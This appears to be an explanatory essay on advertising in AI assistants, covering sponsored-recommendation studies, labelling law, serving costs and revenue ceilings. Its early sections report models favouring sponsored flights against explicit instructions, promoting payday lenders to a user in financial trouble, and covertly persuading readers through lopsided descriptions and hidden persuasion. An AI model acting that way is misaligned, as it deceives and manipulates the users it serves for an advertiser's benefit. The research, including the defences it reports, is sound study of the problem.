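Most models responded at least partly to an instruction to put the customer first, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. This somewhat supports Anthropic's worry that developers can't predict how commercial goals will affect a model's behaviour.

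Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The basic finding therefore holds, but the exact rates are sensitive to how the tests are run. In an early run, a limit on the grading model's output made the rate appear to be 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%.

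Maier and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to ask for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation. This cut the open models' average from 46.9% to 1.0% and the OpenAI models' from 53% to zero. With the prices side by side, it is hard to recommend a $1,350 flight over a similar one for $600. But few people will think to ask for a table, and it helps less when the user shouldn't buy any of the products. When a user described money troubles and the sponsors were payday lenders, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

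Neither team tested the models that free ChatGPT users get now, and OpenAI says the model that writes ChatGPT's answers receives no information from advertisers. The setups they tested are more like a booking assistant that a travel company pays to use through an API.

### Whether people notice and what they choose

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured advertising's effect on real choices. In the study, 2,012 American e-book readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books were "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

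| How the site promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that tries to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

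The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias. Even when the chatbot made no effort to hide its persuasion, only 22.3% of people noticed any bias.

Putting sponsored books first had little effect in the chatbot, and the difference from the search page was not statistically significant. Having the model try to sell the books mattered more. This is reassuring about ChatGPT's present format, in which the model writes the answer without regard to the ad, but it also shows how much would change if OpenAI let ads influence the answers.

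The size of the effect may not mean that AI is unusually persuasive. Schneier on Security cites a review of 121 randomized trials in which AI was about as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. A shop assistant on commission might be equally persuasive, but customers know that shop assistants want to sell them something.

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups, so people who had been persuaded to choose a book seemed to value it as much as anyone else did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion, or roughly one in seven of those who had wanted the book.

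Steering someone to a flight at twice the price does more damage than steering them to a particular book, because the books were all fairly cheap and one good novel can easily replace another. Steering them to a payday loan may do a lot more. Salvi and colleagues tested only books, with one session per person. Over time, real customers might become suspicious or come to rely on the assistant more. Real advertisers would also promote their books to the readers most likely to want them, which could make the persuasion more effective and less harmful.

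### Why labels work better in a list

Search is the obvious counterexample to these fears. Google has shown labelled ads beside its results for more than two decades, and people search more than ever. The 2017 survey also found that people value search very highly, so a service funded by advertising can be extremely useful.

Heavy use doesn't prove that the ads do no harm, because nearly everyone uses a search engine that has them. Brin and Page worried most about bias too slight for users to notice, which would not drive anyone away. Clear labels don't explain why people stay, either. Salvi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that many users struggle to tell which search results are ads.

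A list of search results protects users from some of a sponsor's influence. A traveller looking for a hotel sees ten at once, and each hotel or booking site largely supplies its own description. A sponsor can buy the top position but can't make its rivals' descriptions less appealing. In a chatbot's answer, one model describes all the hotels and decides which to leave out. The comparison table that Maier and colleagues recommend restores some of the protection that a results page gives.

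In the book experiment, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book without a label and an upfront warning, and 55.5% did with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The usual margin of error runs from a reduction of about 12 points to a slight increase. The result is a little less certain still because the researchers ran the two versions a couple of weeks apart with separate groups of volunteers. But even after a 12-point reduction, far more people would choose a sponsored book with the persuasive chatbot than with the neutral one.

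The models' tactics help explain why the label did so little. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they added caveats and warnings to books without sponsors much more often. These caveats and the flat descriptions of rival books were the two tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book. A label on the sponsored book can't tell the reader that the assistant has undersold the others. (The models chose when to use each tactic, so this association may not be entirely causal.)

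A more specific warning may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out an AI agent's manipulative tactics during the conversation. The interface significantly reduced how far the agent changed people's beliefs. People who used it rated the agent's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for people without it, a large difference of 0.84 standard deviations. A provider that earns money from the manipulation is unlikely to offer this tool, so it would probably have to come from someone else.

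In the same experiment, trust in AI generally fell in both groups after they dealt with the manipulative agent. If that also happens outside the laboratory, an assistant that misleads its users harms its honest competitors too, so its owner bears only part of the damage.

Labels become less useful as ads move closer to the answer. Simon describes a range that starts with obvious formats such as ChatGPT's separate box. Sponsored links among an answer's cited sources fall in the middle, with a small "Ad" label that users may miss. At the far end, an assistant asked for the best coffee puts a brand first because the brand paid. A label could mark the brand's name, but the reader would still not know which coffee the assistant would have recommended without the payment.

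### Checking ChatGPT's answers from outside

No published test has shown that advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews from the Netherlands, three times each. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Advertisers' influence on ChatGPT would therefore matter and be hard to detect, because a paid recommendation would often sound like personal advice.

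The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so one suspicious answer doesn't prove that advertising influenced it. Suppose ChatGPT names a hotel in 30% of its answers about Vienna, and the figure rises to 36% after the hotel starts advertising. An auditor would need about 1,000 answers from each period to have a good chance of detecting the change. The hotel might also have become more popular for other reasons, so the auditor would have to track similar hotels that don't advertise.

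The answers tested would have to come from the website that consumers use. Developers' tools are easier to test, but when Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent the same question to ChatGPT's website and its API moments apart, the two shared on average only 12% of the source websites they displayed.

### Laws on labels, children and targeting

American law forbids hidden ads in many cases. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and Wu and colleagues explain that these include a ranking that looks objective but secretly depends on payment. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) likewise concludes that platforms must mark any ads they insert into answers. The European Union's general law against unfair commercial practices also bans undisclosed payment for a higher position in search results.

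Requiring ads to be labelled would not make persuasive answers unprofitable. In the book experiment, the share of people who chose a sponsored book was 6.8 percentage points above chance with neutral placement in the chatbot and 35.5 points above chance with labelled persuasion. If sellers pay for extra sales, labelled persuasion is worth about five times as much to them. OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of its answers therefore limits its revenue more than a labelling rule would, but OpenAI can change that promise.

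U.S. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies in 2026 about their advertising safeguards, according to Ji and colleagues. In March he introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. Ji and colleagues still described it as a proposal in October. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it would have to be introduced again in the next one.

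Given OpenAI's existing policy on under-18s, the bill would probably cost the company little advertising revenue, unless it had to turn off ads for adults whose age it couldn't confirm. The bill would still matter, because a company can drop its own policy whenever it needs more money.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report. OpenAI will have to assess risks to consumers, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and keep a public archive of its ads. Companies have four months to comply, so these duties should take effect around the end of December. With that data, researchers could much more easily check whether advertisers get better treatment in answers.

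The act also bans ads based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health or religion, and ads to children based on any profile of them. But these bans apply to "online platforms", a different legal category from search engines, so it isn't clear that they cover ChatGPT. European privacy law applies in any case and generally requires explicit consent before a company can use someone's health data for advertising.

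These limits have more effect on advertising that depends on a profile of the user. Seufert's proposal to show someone running shoes while she reads about the First World War needs such a profile because it relies on what she has done elsewhere, whereas a hotel ad can be matched to a question about Vienna without one. Meta already excludes the European Union when it uses conversations with its assistant to target ads. If other companies have to be as cautious, they will earn less from European users' conversations that don't involve shopping.

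## What it costs to serve a user and what each user brings in

ChatGPT's ads don't yet cover the cost of serving its free users. They will probably bring in around $800 million in 2026, while one projection puts the cost of serving free users this year at $4.8 billion. The gap may be closing, because ad sales are growing quickly and the cheapest models keep getting cheaper to run. But public figures for the cost of a free message differ by a factor of ten, and the cost at which ads would break even lies between the lowest and highest figures.

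### From a web search to an agent's task

Each Google search cost the company 0.03 to 0.1 cents in 2022 and brought in about 1.6 cents, according to *The economics of Intelligence on Tap*, an essay by the investment firm N47. These figures are rough. N47 also estimates that a search in 2004 cost Google at least as much as it brought in, although the company was profitable at the time.

ChatGPT's early answers cost several times as much as a search. In 2023, *The inference cost of search disruption*, by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that each question cost 0.36 cents, assuming ChatGPT needed almost 29,000 graphics chips. SemiAnalysis warned that Google's search business would become very unprofitable if it used a language model for searches and each search cost half a cent.

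The cost now depends heavily on the task. The table applies the prices in OpenAI's *ChatGPT rate card* to three invented tasks. The agent's task is about the size of the bug fixes in the earlier example, and 90% of what the model reads is text it has already processed, which OpenAI charges less for.

| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Price with GPT-6.2 Sol | Price with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
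| Short answer | 500 | 300 | 0.4 cents | 2 cents |
| Long reasoned answer | 5,000 | 8,000 | 9 cents | 45 cents |
| Agent's task | 2 million | 50,000 | $1.08 | $6.30 |

These are prices to business customers, so OpenAI's own costs are probably lower.

Free users get a much cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that Luna can score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for 0.04 cents a question. That is within N47's range for the cost of a Google search. A real chat may cost more than an exam question because the model processes the earlier conversation again with each new message, and may search the web or draw a picture.

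An agent is much harder to fund with ads. If a free user asked for one $1.08 task a week, serving that user would cost $56 a year, more than 20 times what ChatGPT's ads would bring in per user even if they earned at their Cyber Monday rate all year.

### What makes an answer expensive

Larger models need more computation per token. GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much per token as GPT-6.2 Sol, though part of the difference may reflect what customers will pay for a better model.

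The number of tokens matters just as much, especially the number the model writes. A model can process the words of a question together, but it has to write its answer one token at a time. OpenAI charges five times as much for writing as for reading. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before a short reply, which is why the long answer in the table costs over 20 times as much as the short one. An agent also writes a lot, but it mostly reads, because it rereads its files and earlier steps each time it calls the model. Storing the results of earlier reading earns a discount, which cuts the cost of the agent's task with Sol from $4.50 to $1.08.

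A chip costs nearly the same whether it is busy or idle. Suppose a chip costs $4 an hour and can generate 8 million tokens in that time. A million tokens cost 50 cents at full use, but $2 if requests fill only a quarter of the chip's capacity. Full use is cheaper partly because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each step, and one fetch is enough to generate the next token for a whole batch of users. A popular assistant can fill these batches more easily than a small one, but it still needs spare chips for busy hours.

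NVIDIA's *What is the best way to calculate cost per 1M tokens* gives a cost of two cents per million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small open model, running on NVIDIA's B200 chips. At that rate, a 300-token answer would cost less than a thousandth of a cent. NVIDIA sells the chips and has a reason to choose a flattering case, so the figure is better treated as a lower bound than as a typical cost.

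Electricity is probably a small part of the cost of serving a user. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical question in 2025, which costs 0.003 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Long inputs and reasoning use more. The figures in Electronics Media's *AI’s Power Demand* imply about 19 watt-hours per question, over 60 times as much. That would be surprisingly high for an average that includes hundreds of millions of people asking a cheap model short questions.

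### Revenue per user

ChatGPT's ads had a revenue run rate of $2 billion a year before the holidays, and EconoTimes reports $3 billion after Cyber Monday. Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, that is $1.67 or $2.50 per user per year. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as ads bring in from 144 average users at the lower rate or 96 at the higher one.

These averages include people who don't see ads, and correcting for that requires assumptions. Electronics Media puts paying subscribers at around 50 million of 900 million weekly users, but some of them are on the Go plan and do see ads. If 5% of today's 1.2 billion users have an ad-free plan, and a quarter of the rest live in countries without ads, are under 18 or have turned ads off, then 855 million people see ads.

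| Who is counted | Revenue per user per year at $2 billion | At $3 billion | Users needed to match one $240 subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.2 billion weekly users | $1.67 | $2.50 | 96 to 144 |
| 855 million who see ads (assumed) | $2.34 | $3.51 | 68 to 103 |

Google earns far more per user than ChatGPT. Its search revenue was $63.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to $253 billion a year, or about $100 for each of the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews each month. The true figure should be somewhat lower, because Google probably has more search users than that. Even half as much would be 20 times ChatGPT's $2.50. Mobile Dev Memo takes ChatGPT's low revenue per user as a sign that it has a lot of room to grow. A less hopeful explanation is that people search Google when they want to buy something and ask ChatGPT about everything else.

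Revenue per user also varies by region. Meta last published regional figures for the final quarter of 2023, when it took in $68.44 per Facebook user in the United States and Canada, $23.14 in Europe and $5.52 in Asia-Pacific. These figures are inflated because they include Instagram's revenue, and the holiday quarter is always the strongest. Google can't be compared in the same way because Alphabet reports revenue by region but not users.

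ChatGPT's average ad revenue per user may vary by country in the same way. If Americans were a tenth of the 855 million people who see ads and brought in half of $3 billion in annual ad revenue, each American would bring in about $17.50 a year and everyone else less than $2 each. OpenAI could then make money on free users in Chicago and lose money on free users in Jakarta, even if they asked the same questions.

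In April, Seufert estimated that ChatGPT would earn just over $1 billion a year if it showed ads to every free user in the world, based on how revenue at other ad platforms varies by region. His estimate was too low, because by the autumn ChatGPT was earning twice that rate from ads that had not yet reached every country.

### The break-even for a free user

A free user who sends ten messages a day sends 3,650 a year. If each message costs 0.1 cents, serving that user costs $3.65 a year, which is more than ChatGPT's ads bring in per user. At 0.02 cents per message, the cost falls to 73 cents a year and the ads leave a profit.

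Ten messages a day is well above average. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT usage reaches 700 million users as personal applications dominate platform growth*. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts usage at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. That is about 3.6 messages a day per weekly user, or 1,300 a year.

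The cost per message can be estimated from OpenAI's spending. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate that computing for free users cost around $4 billion in 2025. That is about $6 for each of the roughly 665 million free users, or 0.46 cents a message if they sent as many messages as subscribers. The table compares this with the other estimates.

| Cost per message | Basis | Yearly cost at 10 messages a day | Yearly cost at 3.6 messages a day |
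|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 cents | Assumption | $0.73 | $0.26 |
| 0.04 cents | Exam question on Luna, 2026 | $1.46 | $0.52 |
| 0.1 cents | Assumption | $3.65 | $1.30 |
| 0.36 cents | SemiAnalysis, 2023 | $13.14 | $4.68 |
| 0.46 cents | OpenAI's spending, 2025 | $16.79 | $5.98 |

For an average user, ad revenue of $1.67 to $2.50 covers a cost of 0.13 to 0.19 cents a message. Luna's price for an exam question is well below that, and average spending per message in 2025 was well above it. These two figures are hard to compare directly because the 2025 average includes pictures, uploaded files, web searches and idle chips, and predates Luna.

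For a user who sends ten messages a day, the break-even cost per message depends on how many ads her extra messages carry. If she sees as many ads per message as the average user, she brings in $4.70 to $7 a year and the break-even cost stays the same. If her extra messages are mostly Spanish practice that no advertiser wants, she brings in no more than the average user, and OpenAI makes money on her only if a message costs less than 0.05 to 0.07 cents. Unlimited free chats are therefore a bet that either costs are low or Seufert is right that an assistant can sell ads in almost any conversation.

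The projection for 2026 is less favourable to ads. Beyond10x's *The Math Behind Your $20 Subscription of LLM models*, a newsletter article that draws on Sacra's research, puts OpenAI's inference costs at $14.1 billion for the year. Of that, $4.8 billion is for 850 million free users, or $5.65 per user. Steady ad revenue of $2 billion a year would cover 42% of the cost of serving free users, and $3 billion would cover 63%.

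Comparing a subscriber with 96 or 144 free users also leaves out the cost of serving them. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025. That is roughly $130 for each of the 35 million people who had Plus or Pro that October, and probably less if the sum also covers business customers. A $240 subscription would then leave at least $110. If each free user costs $5.65, each one loses money, so no number of them could match that.

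### Why bills rise while prices fall

Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or a factor of 13 a year. In their science example, the price per question fell from 30 cents with OpenAI's o3-mini model in January 2025 to 0.04 cents with Luna less than 18 months later.

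The price of achieving a given test score falls fastest when that score is new, by 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until rivals catch up. Some of the fall may therefore reflect lower profits for providers rather than cheaper computing. They also warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to real use.

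Other methods give different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from a 10-fold to a 1,000-fold fall each year, depending on the level of performance. It also cites a study of the cost of getting a correct answer, which fell about 24-fold a year on one mathematics test and threefold on another. All these estimates show a rapid fall, but 13-fold is too uncertain to use as a forecast for chat.

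Providers have also cut their costs. The Information's *OpenAI Discovers New Way to Cut Inference Costs in Half* reports that OpenAI's engineers told colleagues in June 2026 that they had more than halved the cost of running existing models. When they applied their methods to visitors without an account, who don't use ChatGPT much, it at one point needed only a couple of hundred graphics chips to serve them. The Information did not learn what the methods were. If OpenAI could halve the projected $4.8 billion cost of serving all its free users, ads at $3 billion a year would more than cover the remaining $2.4 billion.

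However, providers tend to spend the savings on better answers. Suppose a free user sends 1,300 messages a year, which cost the provider 0.1 cents each, or $1.30 in total. If the cost of the same answers falls 13-fold, the provider's bill drops to 10 cents. But if the user then sends twice as many messages, each answer takes four times as many tokens, and the provider switches to a model that costs four times as much per token, the bill rises 32-fold to $3.20.

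To cut costs, OpenAI stopped automatically sending some free users' questions to its reasoning model and made them select that model themselves, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI defaults free users to cheapest model to cut back on costs*. The "Think" button and unlimited text chats OpenAI added in August 2026 will have raised costs again.

People are also using AI more often, with near-daily use more than doubling, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's projected inference costs for 2026 are 68% higher than the $8.4 billion Beyond10x gives for 2025, despite the fall in prices. Total spending on computing, including model training, is tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

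### Costs besides computing

Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021, about 18% of its search revenue, to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, according to evidence in the US government's antitrust case. If OpenAI had to pay the same share of its ad revenue, $2.50 per user would fall to $2.05. Most people now open ChatGPT without being prompted by their phone, so OpenAI may avoid this cost while that habit lasts.

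Sevilla and colleagues report that OpenAI paid Microsoft about 20% of its revenue in 2025, under an agreement that had also given OpenAI money and computing power. Microsoft pays some revenue back, and the two companies were renegotiating, so the net cost is unclear.

AI companies may also have to pay publishers for content, because assistants send publishers fewer visitors than search engines do. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that its owner, News Corp, would receive more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI. That is about 4 cents a year per ChatGPT user, but a company may have to pay many publishers. Using content without paying for it in advance can also be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about a third of its revenue that year, to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

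Selling costs money under any model, and more when each customer needs a salesperson. Selling to small advertisers through OpenAI's self-service system is cheap, but a contract with a bank may take months of work. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million on sales and marketing between August and December 2025, or a little under a tenth of its revenue. Salesforce, Adobe and some other large software companies spend 27% to 35% of theirs.

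OpenAI seems to count the cost of serving free users as a marketing expense. Its reported sales and marketing costs were $2 billion in the first half of 2025, up from $300 million in all of 2024. Sevilla and colleagues think the larger figure includes computing for free users, who are OpenAI's main way of advertising its subscriptions. Now that free users see ads, serving them is also part of the cost of selling those ads. A profit margin that excludes this cost would make the ad business look much more profitable than it is.

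### Margins at Anthropic and OpenAI

Rijo reports, citing Anthropic's prospectus, that the company spent 48% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, down from 251% in the first quarter of 2025. Google's cost of revenues was 12.7% of revenue in 2003, so Anthropic's share looks much higher than that of early search, even in a profitable quarter. The 48% includes work other than answering customers, so the cost of inference alone must be lower.

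The share rose to 58% in the third quarter. According to Sacra, Anthropic blamed the fall in its margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, about half of the quarter's total. A provider whose customers pay by the token can't easily turn them away when demand jumps, so it may have to rent chips however high the price is.

Longer contracts avoid those prices, but the company has to pay for them even if demand falls. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, adds up seven computing contracts worth $630 billion and reports that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. Suppose a company commits to spending $60 billion a year on computing and expects $120 billion in revenue. Computing would take 50% of the expected revenue, but 75% if revenue reached only $80 billion.

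Staff are another large cost, and some measures of profit exclude part of it. Anthropic gave its roughly 5,300 employees $2.2 billion in stock-based pay in the first half of 2026, about 14% of revenue. Its adjusted operating margin of 10% for those six months excludes this pay. After counting the stock-based pay and other excluded items, Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million.

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, OpenAI lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. The loss grew in dollars but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. For 2025, Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion, based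 on accounts that reached the press.

The two companies' margins are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all the revenue from sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays $100 through a partner that keeps $20, the revenue is $100 under Anthropic's method and $80 under OpenAI's. If the computing for that sale costs $48, it takes up 48% of revenue under Anthropic's method and 60% under OpenAI's.

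The cost of serving users explains only part of OpenAI's loss. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, OpenAI took in about $6 billion and spent $4 billion on inference. Staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of the remaining $2 billion, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs and Microsoft's share. But it had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release, more than twice what was left after inference, and it replaced the model after four months.

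Ads could therefore cover the cost of every free user and still leave OpenAI with a large loss. An annual run rate of $3 billion is $750 million a quarter, about 7% of the company's third-quarter loss.

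## How much revenue each model could bring in at most

Whether ads can ever pay for much more than the free plan depends on how much money there is to win. A revenue ceiling is the product of three numbers:

revenue ceiling = budget × share of it that AI can reach × share that AI providers keep

Suppose hotels in Vienna spend $10 million a year on advertising. If travellers plan 30% of their trips with an assistant, about $3 million of that spending could move to assistants. If the assistants' owners have to pay a fifth of that to phone makers and other partners, they keep $2.4 million. The share that providers keep from direct sales is much harder to guess, because competition may force them to sell work for far less than it used to cost.

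The maximum revenues in this section are yearly totals for all AI providers combined, based on roughly the present size of each market. A single company would get only part of each total.

### The size of the advertising market

WPP Media (2025) forecast worldwide ad revenue of $1.14 trillion for 2025, a fifth of which is $228 billion. Google took more than two decades to reach that level. All its ads, including those on YouTube, brought in about $265 billion in 2024, roughly a quarter of the world total.

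The market has grown since. WPP Media now expects it to grow 11% in 2026, to $1.3 trillion (Faisal, 2026, *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year*). The research firm WARC forecasts a similar total, $1.34 trillion (Rijo, 2026, *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026*). A fifth of $1.3 trillion is $260 billion.

Search accounts for about a fifth of the market. WPP expects $279.5 billion from search in 2026, counting traditional search and "generative search", its term for ads in chatbots and around AI answers. In June, the consultancy Madison & Wall estimated $298 billion, according to Digiday's *WPP forecasts AI search ads to become fastest growing channel in advertising*.

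Google's search revenue was running at $253 billion a year in the second quarter, or about 90% of WPP's total for search. Emarketer gives Google only 48.5% of search ad spending, as reported in PPC Land's *WPP Media sees AI as advertising's $1.3 trillion growth engine in 2026* (2026). Emarketer's share is probably lower mainly because it counts product searches on Amazon, which WPP seems to put under commerce. People also ask assistants what to buy, so assistants could reach more ad spending than WPP counts as search.

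Alphabet, Meta and Amazon already hold 57.6% of the advertising market outside China, according to WPP Media's *This Year Next Year 2026 Midyear Forecast* (2026). They also have their own assistants, so advertisers can spend more on AI without OpenAI getting any of it.

### Whether advertising can outgrow the economy

In 1972 the communication scholar Maxwell McCombs argued that spending on mass media stays at a roughly constant share of the economy, so a new medium grows mainly at the expense of older ones. If the same is true of advertising, which is now about 1% of the world's output, the most it can bring in will grow only as fast as the economy.

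WPP Media puts the share at its highest since 1999, above its dot-com peak in 2000. Advertising is set to grow faster than the world economy again in 2026, according to The Media Leader's *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market* (2026). But the share took about 25 years to pass its old peak, which suggests that it moves slowly.

A small change in advertising's growth rate would make a large difference to its revenue by 2030. If revenue grows by 5% a year, roughly in line with the economy, it will reach about $1.6 trillion that year. At 8.5% a year, the rate WPP expects for 2027, it will reach about $1.8 trillion. The difference is about a fifth of the whole advertising market in 2025.

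Those who expect faster growth say that better targeting brings in new advertisers. A small plumbing business with no use for a television campaign can spend $300 a month on clicks from people with broken boilers. Ian Whittaker argues in an analysis cited by PPC Land that small businesses buying ads through self-service systems are increasing their spending faster than large advertisers, and that most forecasts don't account for them.

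Advertising can also draw on other sales budgets. Manufacturers have long paid supermarkets for good shelf positions and discounts, and some of that money now goes into ads on the supermarkets' websites. WPP expects such commerce advertising to grow by 11.9% in 2026, to $201.3 billion. If ads in an assistant could sell office software as reliably as a salesperson, the software company might pay for them with money it now spends on sales commissions.

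But some of the recent growth in advertising comes from the AI boom itself, because AI companies are buying a lot of ads to attract users and developers. WPP gives this as one reason it expects growth. Internet companies also bought a lot of ads before 2000, and advertising fell when their money ran out. WPP thinks the present level is sounder because advertisers are paying for measurable results, and most of them probably are.

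This growth seems unlikely to make search a much larger part of advertising. The Media Leader reports that much of the growth in AI search comes from traditional search budgets. According to 凤凰网's *AI搜索广告迎来爆发期，WPP预计明年市场规模将达229亿美元* (2026), WPP expects traditional search ads to peak at $298.6 billion in 2028 and fall to $249.9 billion by 2031, while generative search passes $120 billion in 2030. If the decline is steady, the two together will bring in about $386 billion in 2030. That is growth of a little over 8% a year from 2026, about the same as WPP expects from all advertising next year.

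### Subscriptions, software and wages

The simplest way to estimate the maximum revenue from consumer subscriptions is to multiply users by price. If 2 billion people use assistants and each pays $20 a month, the total is $480 billion a year. Most will not pay, so the revenue AI companies can actually reach is much smaller. Netflix, one of the most successful consumer subscriptions ever, had about 300 million paying members at the end of 2024 and took in $39 billion that year.

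Businesses spend far more on software than Netflix and its rivals collect from households. The research firm Gartner put worldwide software spending at about $1.2 trillion for 2025. But an AI provider may receive only part of what a customer pays for software that uses its model. If an accounting program costs $50 a month and its maker spends $10 of that on an AI model, the provider receives 20% of the price.

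Wages are a much larger budget than either. The International Labour Organization estimated that 52.4% of the world's income went to workers in 2024, including the self-employed. World output was about $110 trillion, so workers earned around $58 trillion, more than 40 times what advertisers will spend in 2026. Much of that pays for work a language model cannot do without a body, such as nursing, farming and bricklaying, but even a twentieth of the total is $2.9 trillion.

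Because of these numbers, many investors think direct sales could bring in far more revenue than advertising. But the numbers don't account for how much the provider can charge.

### Why buyers may keep most of the savings

Suppose a company pays a bookkeeper $100 to check a month of invoices, and an AI model can do the job with $4 of computing. If only one provider has such a model, it can charge $90, and the company still saves $10. But if a second provider has an equally good model, it can charge $70. The first provider then has a reason to drop its price to $50, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $4.

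If the price settles at $5, the customer saves $95 and the provider has $1 of the $5 left after paying for computing. At that ratio, AI providers would have to replace $2 trillion of work to take in $100 billion, and only $20 billion of that would be left for research, staff and everything else.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, add to this pressure. Any company with suitable chips can run one and sell its output, so the price tends towards the cost of computing even if only one laboratory trained the model. NVIDIA's optimistic figure for this cost was 2 cents per million tokens for one such model. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, a much better model.

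A provider can charge extra for a better model, but only as much as the difference is worth to the customer. If an open-weight model checks the invoices for $3 and leaves mistakes that cost an average of $10 to find and fix, the company will pay up to $13 for a model that makes none. Once the open-weight model stops making those mistakes, the company will pay only $3 for either model. Providers can therefore keep prices up by staying ahead, which means they must keep paying to train new models.

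OpenAI and Anthropic have already cut their prices. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons OpenAI regained momentum against Anthropic. So far, both companies have gained more revenue from extra use than they have lost from lower prices.

Lower prices can also raise the maximum revenue. A shop that would never pay $100 to have its invoices checked every week might well pay $5. If the price then halves to $2.50, the provider's revenue stays the same as long as customers buy twice as much. Some of this would be work that no person is paid to do today, so $58 trillion is not a strict limit. As prices fall, AI tends to reach a larger share of work, while providers tend to keep a smaller share of its value.

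The price of an ad depends on what rival advertisers bid, so competition between assistants does not directly push it down to the cost of the answer. An assistant can sell a hotel a click for $2 even if the answer cost a tenth of a cent. A rival assistant can still take away users by showing fewer ads or giving better answers, and it can offer the hotel another place to advertise. But Google has kept a healthy margin on search ads for more than two decades, even though searchers pay nothing and could switch to Bing in seconds.

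Total spending on advertising is therefore much smaller than total wages, but providers can probably keep a larger share of it. If providers keep 5% of the value of the work AI replaces, AI has to replace $5.2 trillion of work to bring in $260 billion, a fifth of the advertising market. That $5.2 trillion is about 9% of everything the world's workers earn.

### Commissions when an agent does the shopping

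An ad has to reach someone who can act on it. If a traveller tells an agent to book a quiet hotel in Vienna for less than $150 a night, the agent may compare 40 hotels and show her one. Hotels gain nothing from ads she never sees, so they might instead pay the agent's owner a commission on each booking. PPC Land describes a similar argument by WPP Media that messages aimed at people may not be enough once AI agents make a meaningful share of buying decisions.

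Commissions vary a lot between industries. Altman once favoured 2%, while hotel booking sites commonly charge around 15%. When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving ChatGPT, it charged shops a small fee on each purchase. According to press reports in January 2026, the fee was 4% for shops that use Shopify, a company that runs online stores for other businesses.

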